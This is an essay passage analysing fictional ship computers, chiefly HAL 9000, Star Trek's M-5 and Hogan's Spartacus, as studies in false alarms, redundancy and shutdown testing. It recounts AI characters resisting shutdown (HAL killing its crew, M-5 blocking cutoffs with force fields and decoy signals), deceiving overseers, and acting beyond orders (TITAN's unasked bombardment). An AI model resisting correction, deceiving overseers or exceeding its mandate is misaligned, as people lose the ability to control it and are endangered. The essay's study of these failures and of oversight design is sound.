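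Scarcity is a reasonable explanation for the *Enterprise* of 1967 but a poor one for *Sunshine*, which came out forty years later. Icarus is also clearly active, since it keeps an up-to-date oxygen forecast. Even in the 1960s, people could imagine something better. Notes on the ship's computer for *2001*, which survive as the Computer History Museum's *IBM Movie* (2010), include a display that monitors oxygen pressure, temperature and hull leaks.

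Silence also keeps the crew in command, or at least keeps them interesting. Sci-fi Interfaces asks what is left for the hero if the computer can do the heroic things. The article answers with a new version of the *Starship Troopers* scene, in which the computer reports that Ibanez's course is 34 per cent more efficient than its own models, and she explains that she used an unpublished formula from her graduation project. The computer has been working all along in this version, but Ibanez still has knowledge that it lacks.

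Hudson suspects that the *Next Generation* computer already works like this in the background. Officers carry out complicated and unusual orders with one or two taps on a console, which seems impossibly fast. He suggests the computer listens to Picard and puts the right commands in front of the officers, so they only have to check that it understood him and confirm.

The captain's authority is a good reason for a computer to wait for orders, but a weak one for it to wait for questions. If the computer changes course by itself, it takes a decision away from the captain, but if it announces that there are five people aboard, it helps him make a better one. A computer that chooses which facts to mention does steer the crew's attention, and the one Hudson imagines would choose their options as well. But a computer's silence also steers people, as when the crew of *Icarus II* decided to kill a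 man on the basis of a wrong count.

### Computers that warn too often

The opposite danger is a computer that offers so much that people stop listening. Hudson calls Clippy, the cartoon paperclip in Microsoft Word, the true ancestor of the *Enterprise* computer. Clippy popped up to ask whether the user wanted help with a letter, and many people hated it. Such interruptions do more harm on a ship than in a word processor, because a crew that learns to ignore its computer may miss a critical warning.

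False alarms add up quickly on a large ship. Suppose a ship has 1,000 fairly good sensors, each of which gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days. The crew will hear about one false alarm a day. If a real emergency happens once a year, they will hear roughly 365 false alarms for every real one, and they probably wouldn't still run to their posts each time. When the collision alert sounds in "Encounter at Farpoint", Picard first orders someone to "shut off that damned noise". He immediately goes to Yellow Alert as well, so he has taken the warning seriously, but a tired captain might only have the noise shut off.

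An Active Academy would therefore have to be selective, since a captain who received every improved estimate would soon stop reading them. The computer on *Icarus II* would only have needed to compare the number of people breathing with the number of crew known to be alive, and alert the crew if they differed. False alarms would be rare so far from any other ship. This rule would not have helped Dr Crusher, because in her bubble the crew list shrinks along with the crew, so the two numbers always match.

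## HAL 9000 and the fault that was not there

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), co-written with Arthur C. Clarke, the trouble starts with a single false alarm. The spaceship *Discovery* is travelling to Jupiter with five men aboard. Three are hibernating, and the other two, commander David Bowman and his deputy Frank Poole, have little to do because the ship's computer, HAL 9000, runs almost everything. They haven't had the repeated false alarms that might lead a crew to ignore warnings. They hardly consider that HAL might be wrong because, as far as they know, no 9000 computer ever has been.

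HAL talks, plays chess and watches the crew through red camera eyes, including those in the pods, the one-man craft used for work outside the ship. In a television interview, it says the 9000 series computers are all, "by any practical definition of the words, foolproof and incapable of error". It also has a secret order to hide the reason for the mission from Bowman and Poole until they have nearly reached Jupiter. The ship is following a radio signal that an alien object on the Moon sent towards the planet.

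### The AE-35 unit

HAL asks Bowman whether he is having second thoughts about the mission. In the dialogue that Filmsite's *2001* reproduces, HAL mentions rumours of something dug up on the Moon, the tight security, and the three colleagues who came aboard already asleep. Bowman asks if HAL is working up its crew psychology report, and HAL says it is. Then HAL breaks off with "Just a moment" and reports a fault in the AE-35 unit, which the antenna needs to keep the ship in touch with Earth. HAL predicts that the unit will fail completely within 72 hours.

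With Mission Control's permission, Bowman goes out in a pod, fits a spare and brings the suspect unit back. He tests it and finds nothing wrong. HAL calls this puzzling and recommends putting the unit back and letting it fail, because the cause should then be easy to find. It adds that the ship can manage without communication for the short time it would take to replace the unit.

Mission Control then reports that, according to a twin 9000 on Earth, HAL is "in error predicting the fault". The controllers say they are sceptical of this finding and are running more checks. Bowman asks HAL to explain the discrepancy. HAL answers that it "can only be attributable to human error", and says the same of all earlier cases like it. Poole asks whether a 9000 has ever made even the smallest error, and HAL says none has.

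The two men shut themselves in a pod, pretending to inspect a transmitter. They order HAL to rotate the pod, and when nothing happens they conclude that it can't hear them. They agree to refit the unit and to disconnect HAL if the unit keeps working. HAL reads their lips through the pod's window.

When Poole goes out to refit the unit, HAL takes control of his pod and kills him with it. Bowman goes after him in another pod without his helmet. While Bowman is gone, HAL cuts off life support to the three sleeping men, then refuses to let him back in. Bowman opens the emergency airlock with the pod's arms, blows off the pod's door and crosses a short stretch of vacuum. He then removes HAL's memory modules one by one while HAL pleads with him. Scalar's *2001* compares this almost wordless scene to the one in which HAL watches the sleeping men die. HAL ends by singing "Daisy Bell", which Clarke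 had once heard a real computer perform, and a recorded message tells Bowman what the mission is for.

### The second alarm in the novel

Clarke wrote his novel alongside the screenplay, but the plots differ in several relevant ways. In the novel, the ship is bound for Saturn. According to LitCharts' *2001*, Bowman suggests after the test that HAL's fault predictor may be wrong, while Poole thinks their own test equipment is more likely to blame. Mission Control agrees that the unit is sound and hints that they may need to disconnect HAL temporarily. The men discuss this tactfully in front of HAL because they know it is listening, so it doesn't need to read their lips.

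HAL then says that the replacement unit will also fail. In the simplified version on Listen in English, it predicts that the new unit will fail within 24 hours, and Bowman objects that two units can't go wrong within a couple of days. Two bad units in a row would be a remarkable coincidence, so the second alarm suggests that either something in the antenna is damaging them or HAL is misreading it.

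Mission Control tells the men to disconnect HAL, but HAL cuts off the message by making the antenna fail. It kills Poole when he goes out to make the repair. As Bowman starts to wake the others, it opens the airlocks and lets the air out of the ship. Bowman survives by reaching an emergency shelter, which has oxygen and a spacesuit that don't depend on HAL.

### What the crew could check

Bowman learns less from testing the suspect unit than it seems. HAL has said that the unit is working within its limits and will keep doing so until it fails, so Bowman should expect to find it in good order whether HAL is right or wrong. The result counts against HAL only if Bowman's instruments could detect whatever HAL claims to have noticed. Those instruments may not be independent of HAL either, since Poole says HAL controls every aspect of the ship's operations.

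Refitting the unit is a better test because the prediction has a deadline. If the unit still works after three days, HAL was wrong. But if it fails, that doesn't prove HAL right, because HAL runs the ship and may be able to make the unit fail. The novel shows how easily HAL can break the link.

The test also puts a man outside the ship and risks the link to Earth. The men need this link to hear from the twin, and they would need it even more if they disconnected HAL, because they plan to have a computer on the ground control the ship. Nobody suggests leaving the good spare in the antenna and running the old unit indoors for three days. Indoor conditions might have been too different for a fair test, but trying that first would have been safer.

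In the pod, Bowman takes HAL's proposal as a sign of integrity, since refitting the unit would be the surest way to prove HAL wrong. Poole replies, "It would be if he knew he was wrong." A computer with a broken fault predictor might propose the test with complete confidence, and so might one that planned to tamper with the result. Bowman and Poole therefore can't conclude anything from HAL's willingness to be tested until they have carried out the test.

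The crew could have caught HAL in a small error earlier. In a chess game with Poole, HAL announces a checkmate that begins with "Queen to Bishop Three". Murray Campbell, in a chapter reprinted in *HAL Origins*, explains that HAL has counted the squares from the wrong side of the board and should have said "Queen to Bishop six". Campbell helped build Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. He finds it realistic that Poole resigns almost at once without working through the moves. Poole doesn't look for an error because he has never considered that HAL could make one. Spock had used chess to test a computer in "Court Martial" the year before the film came out, but Poole plays only as a pastime.

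The order to rotate the pod is also a poor test, because HAL could have heard it and kept still. HAL may indeed have been unable to hear the men, since it later tells Bowman that it saw their lips move, but they had forgotten that it could still see them.

### Two machines, then three

The twin on Earth is the nearest thing the crew have to an independent check, but when the two machines disagree, at least one is wrong and the crew can't tell which from the disagreement alone. If each gives a wrong answer with the same small probability *p*, independently of the other, the chance that HAL is wrong and the twin right is *p*(1 − *p*). The chance of the reverse is the same, so when they disagree, each is equally likely to be wrong.

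HAL's appeal to its record can't settle which of the two computers is wrong, because its twin belongs to the same series and shares that record. If no 9000 ever errs, the disagreement must be due to "human error", meaning that people gave the two machines different data or misread a result. But if investigators blame every discrepancy on human error, the record will look perfect however often the machines are wrong.

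Bowman and Poole could learn more by asking why HAL and its twin disagree. Two identical computers running the same program on the same data should give the same answer, even if it is wrong. If they don't, something differs, such as the data, a damaged part or their instructions. HAL has spent months hiding the purpose of the mission from the two men, and the twin presumably has not. The officials who gave the secret order could have thought of this explanation, but Bowman and Poole couldn't, because they didn't know about the order.

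In the novel, Mission Control has two 9000s, and both disagree with HAL. Engineers build a similar majority vote into computers that must not fail. Lyons and Vanderkulk examined the method in 1962 in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*. A designer makes three copies of each part of a computer, and a voting circuit passes on the output that at least two of them share.

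The benefit is easy to calculate for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a unit is about to fail. The majority is wrong if exactly two machines err, which can happen in three ways and has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or if all three err, which has probability *p*³. Adding these gives

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If each machine is wrong once in a hundred times, *p* is 0.01 and the majority is wrong with probability 0.000298, or about once in 3,400 times. The two extra machines have therefore reduced the error rate by a factor of more than thirty.

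The computer that steered the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, had triplicated logic. NASA put this logic at about twenty times as reliable as a single version would have been over a 250-hour mission, or about ten days. On a longer voyage each copy has more time to break, and three copies are more reliable than one only while *p*, the chance that each copy fails, is below one half. If nobody can repair the copies and each has a 60 per cent chance of failing before the ship arrives, the majority fails about 65 per cent of the time.

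The calculation also assumes that the voting circuit never fails, whereas Lyons and Vanderkulk allowed for imperfect ones. In the novel, the weak point is how the result reaches the crew. HAL loses the vote two to one, but the result has to come through an antenna that HAL controls.

### Copies with the same flaw

The vote is most useful when the computers fail independently. Failures from worn-out parts are often independent, because a loose connection in one computer doesn't loosen a connection in the next. But a mistake in the program is in every copy of it. If three identical computers encounter the situation that exposes the mistake, all three will give the same wrong answer, which is called a common-mode failure, and the vote will be unanimous.

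Suppose again that each machine errs about once in a hundred times, but that one error in ten comes from a flaw that all the copies share. The shared flaw then defeats the whole group with probability 0.001, and no vote can correct it. The other errors are independent, with a probability of about 0.009 for each machine. For three machines, the total is about

0.001 + 3(0.009)² − 2(0.009)³ ≈ 0.0012.

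| Arrangement | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One machine | 0.0100 |
| Three machines, all errors independent | 0.0003 |
| Three machines, one error in ten shared | 0.0012 |
| Five machines, one error in ten shared | 0.0010 |
| Any number of machines, all errors shared | 0.0100 |

So a small shared flaw makes the group of three about four times as likely to be wrong. Adding two more copies hardly helps, because they have the flaw too.

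In *HAL's Legacy* (Stork, 1998), scientists compare HAL with real computers. Ravishankar Iyer's chapter, which takes its title from HAL's boast that it is foolproof, reviews how engineers make computers reliable. According to the summary in Stork's introduction, we could make the hardware of a computer as large as HAL reliable enough for a long space mission, but the techniques for hardware work better than those for software. Software needs an alternative that doesn't repeat the original mistake. One approach, included in an overview by Iyer, Patel and colleagues (1991), is design diversity, in which separate teams write different programs for the same job.

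HAL would probably make some mistakes even if its program contained no flaws. Its name stands for "Heuristically programmed ALgorithmic computer", and a heuristic is a rule of thumb for finding a good answer without examining every possibility. A computer needs such rules for problems like chess, where Campbell counts 400 possible positions after each player has moved once and trillions after five moves each. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in The MIT Press Reader's *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, argues that a heuristic program must cut its search short, so it can always miss something, however rarely. He quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who said that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. Dennett thinks HAL can be extremely reliable without being literally foolproof, and that the phrase "by any practical definition of the words" makes its boast reasonable.

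The false alarm is therefore believable. It is harder to believe that the designers of a computer that has to rely on heuristics would let the crew think it never errs and give them no procedure for when it does.

### The Space Shuttle's fifth computer

The Space Shuttle, which first flew in 1981, needed its computers almost as much as *Discovery* needs HAL. James Tomayko's history, *Computers in Spaceflight*, explains that NASA protected the Shuttle by duplicating equipment, often with four copies of the same unit, and that managing the copies became a large problem in itself. During critical phases such as launch and landing, four computers ran the same primary software. This design let the Shuttle operate normally after one failure and get home safely after a second.

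At first NASA planned no backup for the four computers. According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System*, it changed its mind partly because a generic software error could affect all four at once, and partly because it worried about the complexity of a system whose computers had to stay so tightly synchronized. A fifth computer running the same software would have added little protection against a software error, as the table shows. NASA therefore gave the fifth computer different software, written by a different company, according to Johnson's *Space Shuttle General Purpose Computer (GPC) Case Study*.

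The Shuttle's backup software was much simpler than the primary. NASA's *Data Processing* explains that it ran only during critical phases and could do little more than get the Shuttle into orbit or back to Earth. Programmers have fewer chances to make mistakes in a simple program. Bowman and Poole want roughly this kind of backup when they talk of cutting HAL's higher functions and keeping the automatic ones, but nobody has built one for *Discovery*, so they have to plan it themselves while sitting in a pod.

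The Shuttle's two programs weren't completely separate. The fifth computer followed the other four to keep track of the vehicle's state, which it needed to know to take over. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) calls the two systems "essentially independent" but notes that programmers wrote both in the same language, HAL/S (High-order Assembly Language). Two teams working from the same requirements may also misunderstand them in the same way.

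The connection between the primary and backup programs caused trouble before the Shuttle had even flown. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the first scheduled launch, astronauts and technicians tried to start the backup software and couldn't. Jack Garman of NASA later wrote that it could not possibly have started properly while the primary software was already running in the other four computers. The failure delayed the launch, although the backup was there only to protect the flight. An independent check can cause such delays, but a delay on the ground is a small drawback compared with the protection it gives against an error that could disable four computers at once.

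*Discovery* has no such protection. Its second opinion comes from HAL's twin, another 9000 hundreds of millions of miles away. This works only because the twin doesn't share HAL's fault. If the fault had been in the 9000 series' design, the twin would have confirmed the warning, and the crew would have gone on trusting HAL.

### An error or a lie?

The film never explains why HAL reports a fault that isn't there. The usual explanation comes from Clarke's novel, in which HAL's designers built it to report accurately, but its orders force it to deceive the crew. In LitCharts' summary, hiding the truth makes HAL feel guilty, the guilt leads it to predict the fault mistakenly, and the threat of disconnection, which HAL regards as death, leads it to kill.

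The film partly supports this. HAL is already hiding the purpose of the voyage when it tells the interviewer that no 9000 computer has ever "distorted information". Its questions to Bowman just before the alarm all concern the secret, and the recorded message at the end confirms that HAL knew it. But nothing in the film shows that keeping the secret damaged HAL's ability to predict faults. The step from guilt to a wrong forecast about an antenna is also the weakest part of the novel's account if we think of HAL as a machine, since one program can withhold a fact while another monitors the equipment correctly. Clarke makes the step easier to accept by comparing HAL to a neurotic who can't see his own symptoms. Earth monitors HAL through the antenna, so HAL has a motive, which it wouldn't admit even to itself, for breaking the link.

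Clarke explains HAL's behaviour in his sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), in which HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, restarts it. HAL was designed for "the accurate processing of information without distortion or concealment", but Chandra finds that officials ordered it to conceal the alien object for reasons of national security. The contradiction trapped HAL in what Clarke calls a Hofstadter-Moebius loop, an invented term, and made it paranoid. Killing the crew would let it obey both instructions, because there would be nobody left to deceive.

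Here the killings solve HAL's problem, and the plan to disconnect it matters less. A similar conflict burned out Consolidated's machine in "Escape!", but HAL can resolve its own by killing people because apparently nothing in its instructions forbids it.

The sequel's plot is some evidence for Chandra's diagnosis. He tells HAL that it will probably be destroyed if it helps the new crew escape, and it helps them anyway. In the 1984 film of the sequel, the crew repeat the original mistake by lying to HAL about the danger at first, but HAL cooperates once it learns the truth. However, *2010* appeared fourteen years after the first film, and Kubrick didn't make the screen version. *2010* is good evidence of what Clarke thought had happened to HAL, but it can't settle what the earlier film left open. The sequels also disagree on who was to blame for the order, which comes from the official Heywood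 Floyd in the book and from the White House in the film.

HAL may instead have been lying. Shmoop's *2001* suggests that it may have invented the fault to get an astronaut outside, where it could kill him, perhaps because it thought Bowman had guessed the secret. The timing fits, and so does the choice of a part that connects the ship to Earth. Campbell's analysis of the chess game also shows that HAL can exploit a human weakness, because it plays an early move that isn't the best available but sets a trap for a player of Poole's strength.

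The false fault report makes little sense as a murder plot. Bowman goes out first, alone, and HAL lets him come back. HAL also tells a lie that anyone can disprove by waiting three days, although it could have chosen one without a deadline. Stork's introduction reports that Dave Wilkins, who wrote the book's chapter on planning, thought HAL wasn't particularly good at it. Bad planning could explain these mistakes, but the same explanation could be used to defend almost any theory of what HAL intended.

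HAL may simply have made a mistake. The chess slip fits this explanation, though Campbell says only Kubrick could say whether it was a deliberate clue or an oversight in the script. If Dennett is right about heuristic programs, a rare false alarm doesn't need a special cause such as guilt or a plot.

HAL's motive for the killings is much clearer than its motive for the alarm, at least in the film. HAL shows no sign of wanting to harm anyone until it has read the men's lips, and it attacks at the next opportunity. It tells Bowman that it knows they were planning to disconnect it, that it can't allow this, and that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. The film doesn't reveal whether HAL is protecting itself or the mission, and HAL may see no difference, since it is the only one awake who knows what the mission is.

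### Athena, Minsky and IBM

The computer went through several versions before it became HAL. In the earliest draft it was a roughly humanoid robot called Socrates, whose designer asks it to turn off the oxygen to two hibernating men as a demonstration. Socrates refuses, citing Asimov's First Law. In the finished film, HAL kills three hibernating men by shutting off their life support.

In a later draft the computer is called Athena. An astronaut dies when his pod hits the main antenna and tears it loose, and Poole dies during an attempt to wake him from hibernation. Athena announces that he will have to be replaced with "a spare unit". When Bowman wants to go after the drifting antenna, Athena refuses to let him out because Directive 15 forbids leaving the ship unattended. He has to modify Athena's program first, while the antenna drifts further away.

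Athena's failure is more ordinary than HAL's and easier to believe. Directive 15 is a sensible rule, but whoever wrote it apparently didn't foresee a lone survivor who had to go outside to save the mission. Athena applies the rule literally and tells Bowman which rule it is following, so he knows what to change. Kubrick and Clarke replaced Athena with a computer whose reasons the crew can't see, which makes a better film but gives engineers less to learn from.

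The Register's *2001* (2018) describes another early script, in which a benevolent second HAL tries to thwart its evil twin. If both were aboard, the crew would have to decide which to believe, and each would presumably claim to be the good one. The finished film keeps a twin but puts it on Earth, where it can only send advice.

Kubrick also consulted Marvin Minsky, who helped found artificial intelligence. In Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, Minsky recalls that Kubrick asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky answered that their voices would be very good but that he doubted they would understand much of what they said. HAL goes well beyond this prediction, since it can discuss a man's doubts with him.

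Minsky says in *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron* that Kubrick wouldn't tell him the plot, so he knew little about HAL except that the film would contain an intelligent machine. His involvement therefore doesn't show that experts found HAL's breakdown plausible. According to Stork, who spent years building computers that read lips, Clarke thought the conversation in the pod was the only scene that was technologically implausible for 2001.

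IBM advised the production too, and its logo appears on props, including a keypad on the arm of Poole's spacesuit. Fans later noticed that each letter of "HAL" comes one place before the matching letter of "IBM" in the alphabet. Clarke and Kubrick both denied intending this, and Clarke said they would have changed the name if they had spotted it, because IBM had been so helpful. When IBM learned during production that the film featured a homicidal computer, it agreed to remain associated with the film as long as it was clear that any "equipment failure" had nothing to do with its products.

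## Machines that resist being switched off: M-5 and Spartacus

Bowman disconnects HAL because he can reach its memory modules and pull them out by hand. Less than a month before *2001* opened, as Scalar notes, *Star Trek* showed a ship's computer that protects itself better. In "The Ultimate Computer", first broadcast on 8 March 1968, an experimental machine called M-5 takes control of the *Enterprise*, and nobody aboard can turn it off.

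James P. Hogan, a British novelist who had sold computers for a living, based his 1979 novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* on the same problem. Its researchers give a computer called Spartacus a survival instinct, then attack it to find out whether they can still shut it down. Hogan partly owed his career to *2001*. He told Truesdale (1993), in *Classic James P. Hogan Interview*, that he admired the film's technical detail but complained so much about its ending that his colleagues dared him to write something better and bet him that he would never get it published.

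### M-5 runs the *Enterprise*

The mathematician Laurence N. Wolfe's original story for "The Ultimate Computer" focused on the machine and its inventor. D. C. Fontana rewrote it extensively and added Captain Kirk's fear that a machine will replace him, according to *Star Trek Re-Watch* (Atkinson and Myers, 2010).

Starfleet, the service that owns the *Enterprise*, orders Kirk to leave all but twenty of his crew at a space station. Commodore Wesley tells him that M-5 will run the ship in a war game against other Starfleet ships. M-5's inventor, Dr Richard Daystrom, also designed the computers that starships already use. M-1 to M-4 did not quite work, but he says M-5 is ready to take total control. Kirk senses danger, but worries that he is only protecting his job.

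At first the crew can check what M-5 does. The helmsman and navigator watch closely as it makes a few simple course corrections. When the ship reaches a planet, Kirk chooses a landing party before he looks at M-5's choice. M-5's readings of the atmosphere match Spock's. Its landing party isn't obviously wrong, though it has a different geologist from Kirk's and leaves out Kirk and Dr McCoy as non-essential.

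The first real warning comes when systems start shutting down around the ship. The engineer, Scott, traces the cause to M-5, which is cutting power and life support to empty decks while drawing more power for itself. Daystrom, who has staked his reputation on M-5, says it is working as it should, and nobody else aboard understands it well enough to check.

Before anyone can investigate further, the starships *Lexington* and *Excalibur* begin a surprise drill. M-5 beats them both, reacting faster than any crew could. Wesley sends his compliments to M-5 and to "Captain Dunsel". Cadets use "dunsel" as slang for a part that serves no purpose.

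After this success nobody asks about the power again, although Wesley's fleet held only one drill before the main exercise, and one good drill is weak evidence. If M-5 had a one in five chance of mistaking a drill for an attack, it would still get through a single drill safely four times out of five. Even if the chance were one in twenty, it would get through 58 drills in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051).

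The next warning is much harder to dismiss. M-5 detects the *Woden*, a robot ore freighter outside the war game, then changes course and destroys it with torpedoes. Kirk tries to take back control and can't. The freighter had no crew, so nobody has died yet, but from this point the *Enterprise* crew are trying to stop M-5.

### Three failed attempts to cut it off

Kirk first goes to engineering to switch M-5 off, but M-5 has put up a force field, which throws him across the room. Scott then tells Ensign Harper to disconnect M-5's power supply. M-5 connects itself directly to the ship's engines, and the energy kills Harper. Daystrom says that Harper merely got in the way.

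Spock and Scott next crawl into a service tube to cut M-5's link to navigation, and they think they have succeeded. But M-5 has moved its commands to new lines, so the circuits they have been working on no longer do anything. According to Memory Alpha, the two men were misled by false signals that M-5 kept sending down the old lines.

M-5 could defeat all three attempts because it controlled something that each of them depended on. McCoy remarks, "Fantastic machine, the M-5. No off switch." The crew needed to install a cutoff before the test that M-5 could neither block nor imitate.

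The decoy strikes Spock as almost human. Daystrom then reveals that he built M-5 on human engrams, or memory patterns, which turn out to be his own. He made his great discovery young and has since spent his life trying to show that it wasn't luck. When McCoy demands that he find a way to shut M-5 down, Daystrom calls it a child that is still learning and argues that it will save lives by doing dangerous work in space. The only expert the crew can consult is also the person least likely to want to condemn the machine. In a draft script for a later *Star Trek* episode, "The Offspring", an admiral blames the disaster on Daystrom working almost alone.

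Four starships now approach for the main exercise, and M-5 attacks them at full power. It kills 53 people on the *Lexington* and everyone on the *Excalibur*. It also controls communications, so Kirk can't warn anyone. Wesley assumes Kirk is responsible and gets permission to destroy the *Enterprise*. One of Atkinson and Myers's readers fairly asks why nobody in the fleet suspects a computer malfunction, since they are there to test a computer.

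Reactor's *The Ultimate Computer* describes how Daystrom tries to reason with M-5. He tells it that it is committing murder although he created it to save people, but he soon starts raving about his own disappointments and Spock has to knock him out. Kirk then asks M-5 why it must survive. It says it will replace people in dangerous jobs and must survive "so man may be protected". When Kirk asks if it has to survive by murder, M-5 replies that it cannot murder, because murder is against the laws of man and God. Kirk convinces it that it has murdered the crew of the *Excalibur* and that the penalty is death, and it shuts itself down.

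The *Enterprise* is still in danger from Wesley's ships. Scott can restore the shields but not communications, and Kirk orders him to leave the shields down, hoping that Wesley will understand. Wesley suspects a trap but calls off the attack. Spock says afterwards that M-5 should logically have set such a trap. Kirk answers that he knew Wesley and gambled on his humanity.

### A request on the Moon

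*The Two Faces of Tomorrow* begins with a survey crew who want to reshape some ground on the Moon for an engineering project. According to Daily Kos' *About A I where a classic SciFi work might offer some ideas*, they give their survey data to TITAN, the computer network that manages the world's affairs, and ask what resources are available. TITAN has recently received HESPER, a set of routines that let it teach itself. It finds its own way to do the job it thinks they want and carries it out without telling anyone. It uses a mass driver on the Moon, a launcher that throws material at high speed, to bombard the site with rocks while people are nearby, and they narrowly escape death.

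Asimov's Brain sent off its ship because nobody had told it to wait, but it was also playing a joke. TITAN has no sense of humour, so a joke can't explain what it did. The surveyors didn't tell it that the work must not kill them, because a human contractor wouldn't need to be told. They had also only asked what was available, but TITAN treated the question as an order to begin.

Dr Raymond Dyer, who helped develop the technology, already runs a laboratory that tries to teach computers common sense. A program there called FISE controls Hector, a character in a simulated world. One reader on LibraryThing's page for *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* enjoyed the scene in which Hector tries to fry an egg, because it shows the gap between intelligence and common sense.

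The government now has to decide whether to remove HESPER, replace it with something better or give up on more intelligent computers. Giving up would also cause problems, because the network's work will get harder and the existing system will not keep up. But nobody can safely test a more capable system on a planet that depends on it.

### Janus and Spartacus

Dyer remembers a space station that housed dangerous biological research because a leak on Earth was too great a risk. He proposes isolating a computer the same way. The authorities take over a nearly finished orbital city and factory. They name it Janus, after the two-faced Roman god, because the future could go either way. The army runs the project, and Dyer leads the computing team.

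The team puts Spartacus in charge of the station and gives it drones that can repair it. It can also use the factory to make parts and improve its own hardware. Leaving these out would make Spartacus easier to shut down, but the test would be less useful because a future network on Earth would have similar equipment.

The researchers also give Spartacus a survival instinct. A Goodreads reader of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* complains that they "just program it in", which seems to assume what they want to find out. But the researchers already have an argument that a survival drive could appear by itself. If a system develops an overriding purpose, it will soon work out that "its own continued existence was an essential prerequisite" for achieving it. Another Goodreads reader compares this passage to computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark in *Human Compatible* (2019) that you can't fetch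 the coffee if you're dead. M-5 reasons the same way when it says it must survive so that it can protect people.

The researchers can therefore treat Spartacus as a worst case. If they can switch off a computer that has a strong survival instinct and the tools to act on it, they can probably switch off one of the same size with a weaker instinct. They would learn less from failing, because a computer with a weaker instinct might not resist at all. Success would still leave some doubt about whether people could switch off the network on Earth, where it would have far more places to hide a spare power supply than on a space station.

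At first, life on Janus is pleasant, and Spartacus runs the station well. Then the testers start to interfere with Spartacus, for example by cutting off its power. They reason that a computer on Earth would eventually face similar disruptions.

Spartacus doesn't know what people are, so it doesn't know that anyone is attacking it, only that something keeps stopping it from doing its work. As it gets around each obstacle, the testers try something stronger, and it gradually realizes that something outside it is causing the trouble. It eventually decides that the humans are its biggest problem. By then people are dying, and both sides are still trying to work out what the other is doing.

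The general in command, Mark Linsay, at one point ignores Dyer's advice about how to defend the station, and Dyer turns out to be right. Linsay's final assault saves lives but doesn't stop Spartacus. The President has had a nuclear bomb hidden on Janus, which most people there don't know about, so that he can destroy the station if everything else fails.

The testers fail to shut Spartacus down. It comes to see people as fellow intelligences and stops fighting them, and the bomb does not go off. The LibraryThing reader who describes this ending points out that Hogan prepares for it earlier, when Hector protects his dog in the simulation. Another reader finds the ending a little unbelievable because it relies on a career soldier accepting the scientists' theories over his own common sense. Wesley takes a similar risk when he holds his fire.

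In issue #12 (of 13) of Yukinobu Hoshino's comic version, Dark Horse's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, the bomb is due to explode in 28 minutes, and Dyer has to keep the station from splitting in two while he tries to persuade Spartacus to cooperate.

It isn't clear how much Marvin Minsky, who also advised Kubrick on *2001*, contributed to Hogan's novel. One LibraryThing reader says that Hogan acknowledges him. A Goodreads reader says that Hogan consulted him and learned that a machine can carry out its instructions in surprising ways, especially if its program can learn. The two men certainly knew each other later. Truesdale reports that when Hogan described an idea for linking people to virtual reality, Minsky said that it might just work, but that idea was for a different novel, *Realtime Interrupt*.

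### How good were the tests?

Starfleet tests M-5 on a warship with live torpedoes, among crewed ships and within reach of passing freighters. Removing most of the *Enterprise*'s crew protects those people but leaves fewer to take over if M-5 fails. Starfleet doesn't seem to have considered unloading the torpedoes for the test. The researchers in Hogan's novel at least put their machine, Spartacus, on a station where it can't easily reach Earth. But they also put many people on the station, and Spartacus controls the air and power they need.

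Starfleet could have run the war game without giving M-5 control of communications. With a radio independent of the ship's computer, Kirk could have warned Wesley as soon as M-5 destroyed the freighter. The *Excalibur*'s crew might then have lived, even though nobody could switch M-5 off.

Kirk has the authority to stop the test but can't do it. Wesley can stop it only by destroying the ship and everyone aboard, and he has to decide without knowing what has happened on the *Enterprise*. On Janus, Linsay commands the soldiers and Dyer understands the machine, which causes trouble when they disagree. The President's bomb is the only way to stop Spartacus without defeating its drones, but it is so destructive that he can use it only after the test has failed.

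Keeping the bomb secret may have been sensible, because if everyone had known about it, Spartacus might have found out and had the drones disarm it. But the people on Janus had a strong interest in knowing that their own side might blow them up. If they had been told, they could have weighed the danger before moving in.

M-5 also needs to recognise a drill, because in a war game it should only pretend to fight. It does no harm in the first drill, but this doesn't prove that it knows the attack is simulated, because the attackers may not have looked dangerous enough. In the main exercise it evidently takes the approaching ships for real enemies. Scalar attributes M-5's failure to a lack of context and an overly literal reading of its programming. M-5 clearly lacks context, but literalness doesn't explain the decoy circuits, since nobody had ordered it to fool its own crew.

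Dyer's team largely avoid this difficulty by actually cutting the power. Spartacus doesn't need to know whether it is in a test, because the right response to losing power is much the same either way. The testers can also be fairly confident that it isn't behaving well just to pass, since it doesn't know anyone is watching. Researchers have since run shutdown tests on real language models, whose training data may include descriptions of such tests. The drawback of the team's approach is that the attacks on Janus are real and cause casualties.

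One Goodreads reader asks why nobody taught Spartacus what a human was before the test began. It's a good question, because Spartacus stops fighting once it understands that there are other minds on the station. The researchers might have answered that they wanted a worst case, since TITAN had nearly killed the surveyors without meaning them any harm and another computer could do the same. But they could have run a second test with a computer that knew about people from the start, to learn how much of the fighting came from its survival instinct and how much from ignorance.

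### Defeating a computer by argument

Kirk had defeated another machine by arguing with it earlier in the same season. In "The Changeling", a space probe called Nomad kills, or "sterilises", anything imperfect, but obeys Kirk because it mistakes him for its creator. According to *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch The Changeling* (2015), Kirk reveals that its real creator was Jackson Roykirk, who is long dead. Nomad has therefore made an error and, by its own rule, must sterilise itself.

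People often call this defeating a computer by paradox, but neither of Kirk's arguments contains one. Each applies a general rule to a single case:

- Anything that makes an error must be sterilised. Nomad has made an error. Therefore Nomad must be sterilised.
- Anyone who commits murder must die. M-5 has committed murder. Therefore M-5 must die.

Both conclusions follow from their premises, and a computer could act on either without confusion. The difficulty is getting it to accept the premises. M-5 first says that it cannot murder, and it could have stuck to that. It might have argued that it fired in self-defence, or that killing in a battle isn't murder. It could also have accepted the verdict but postponed the sentence, arguing that it still had lives to save.

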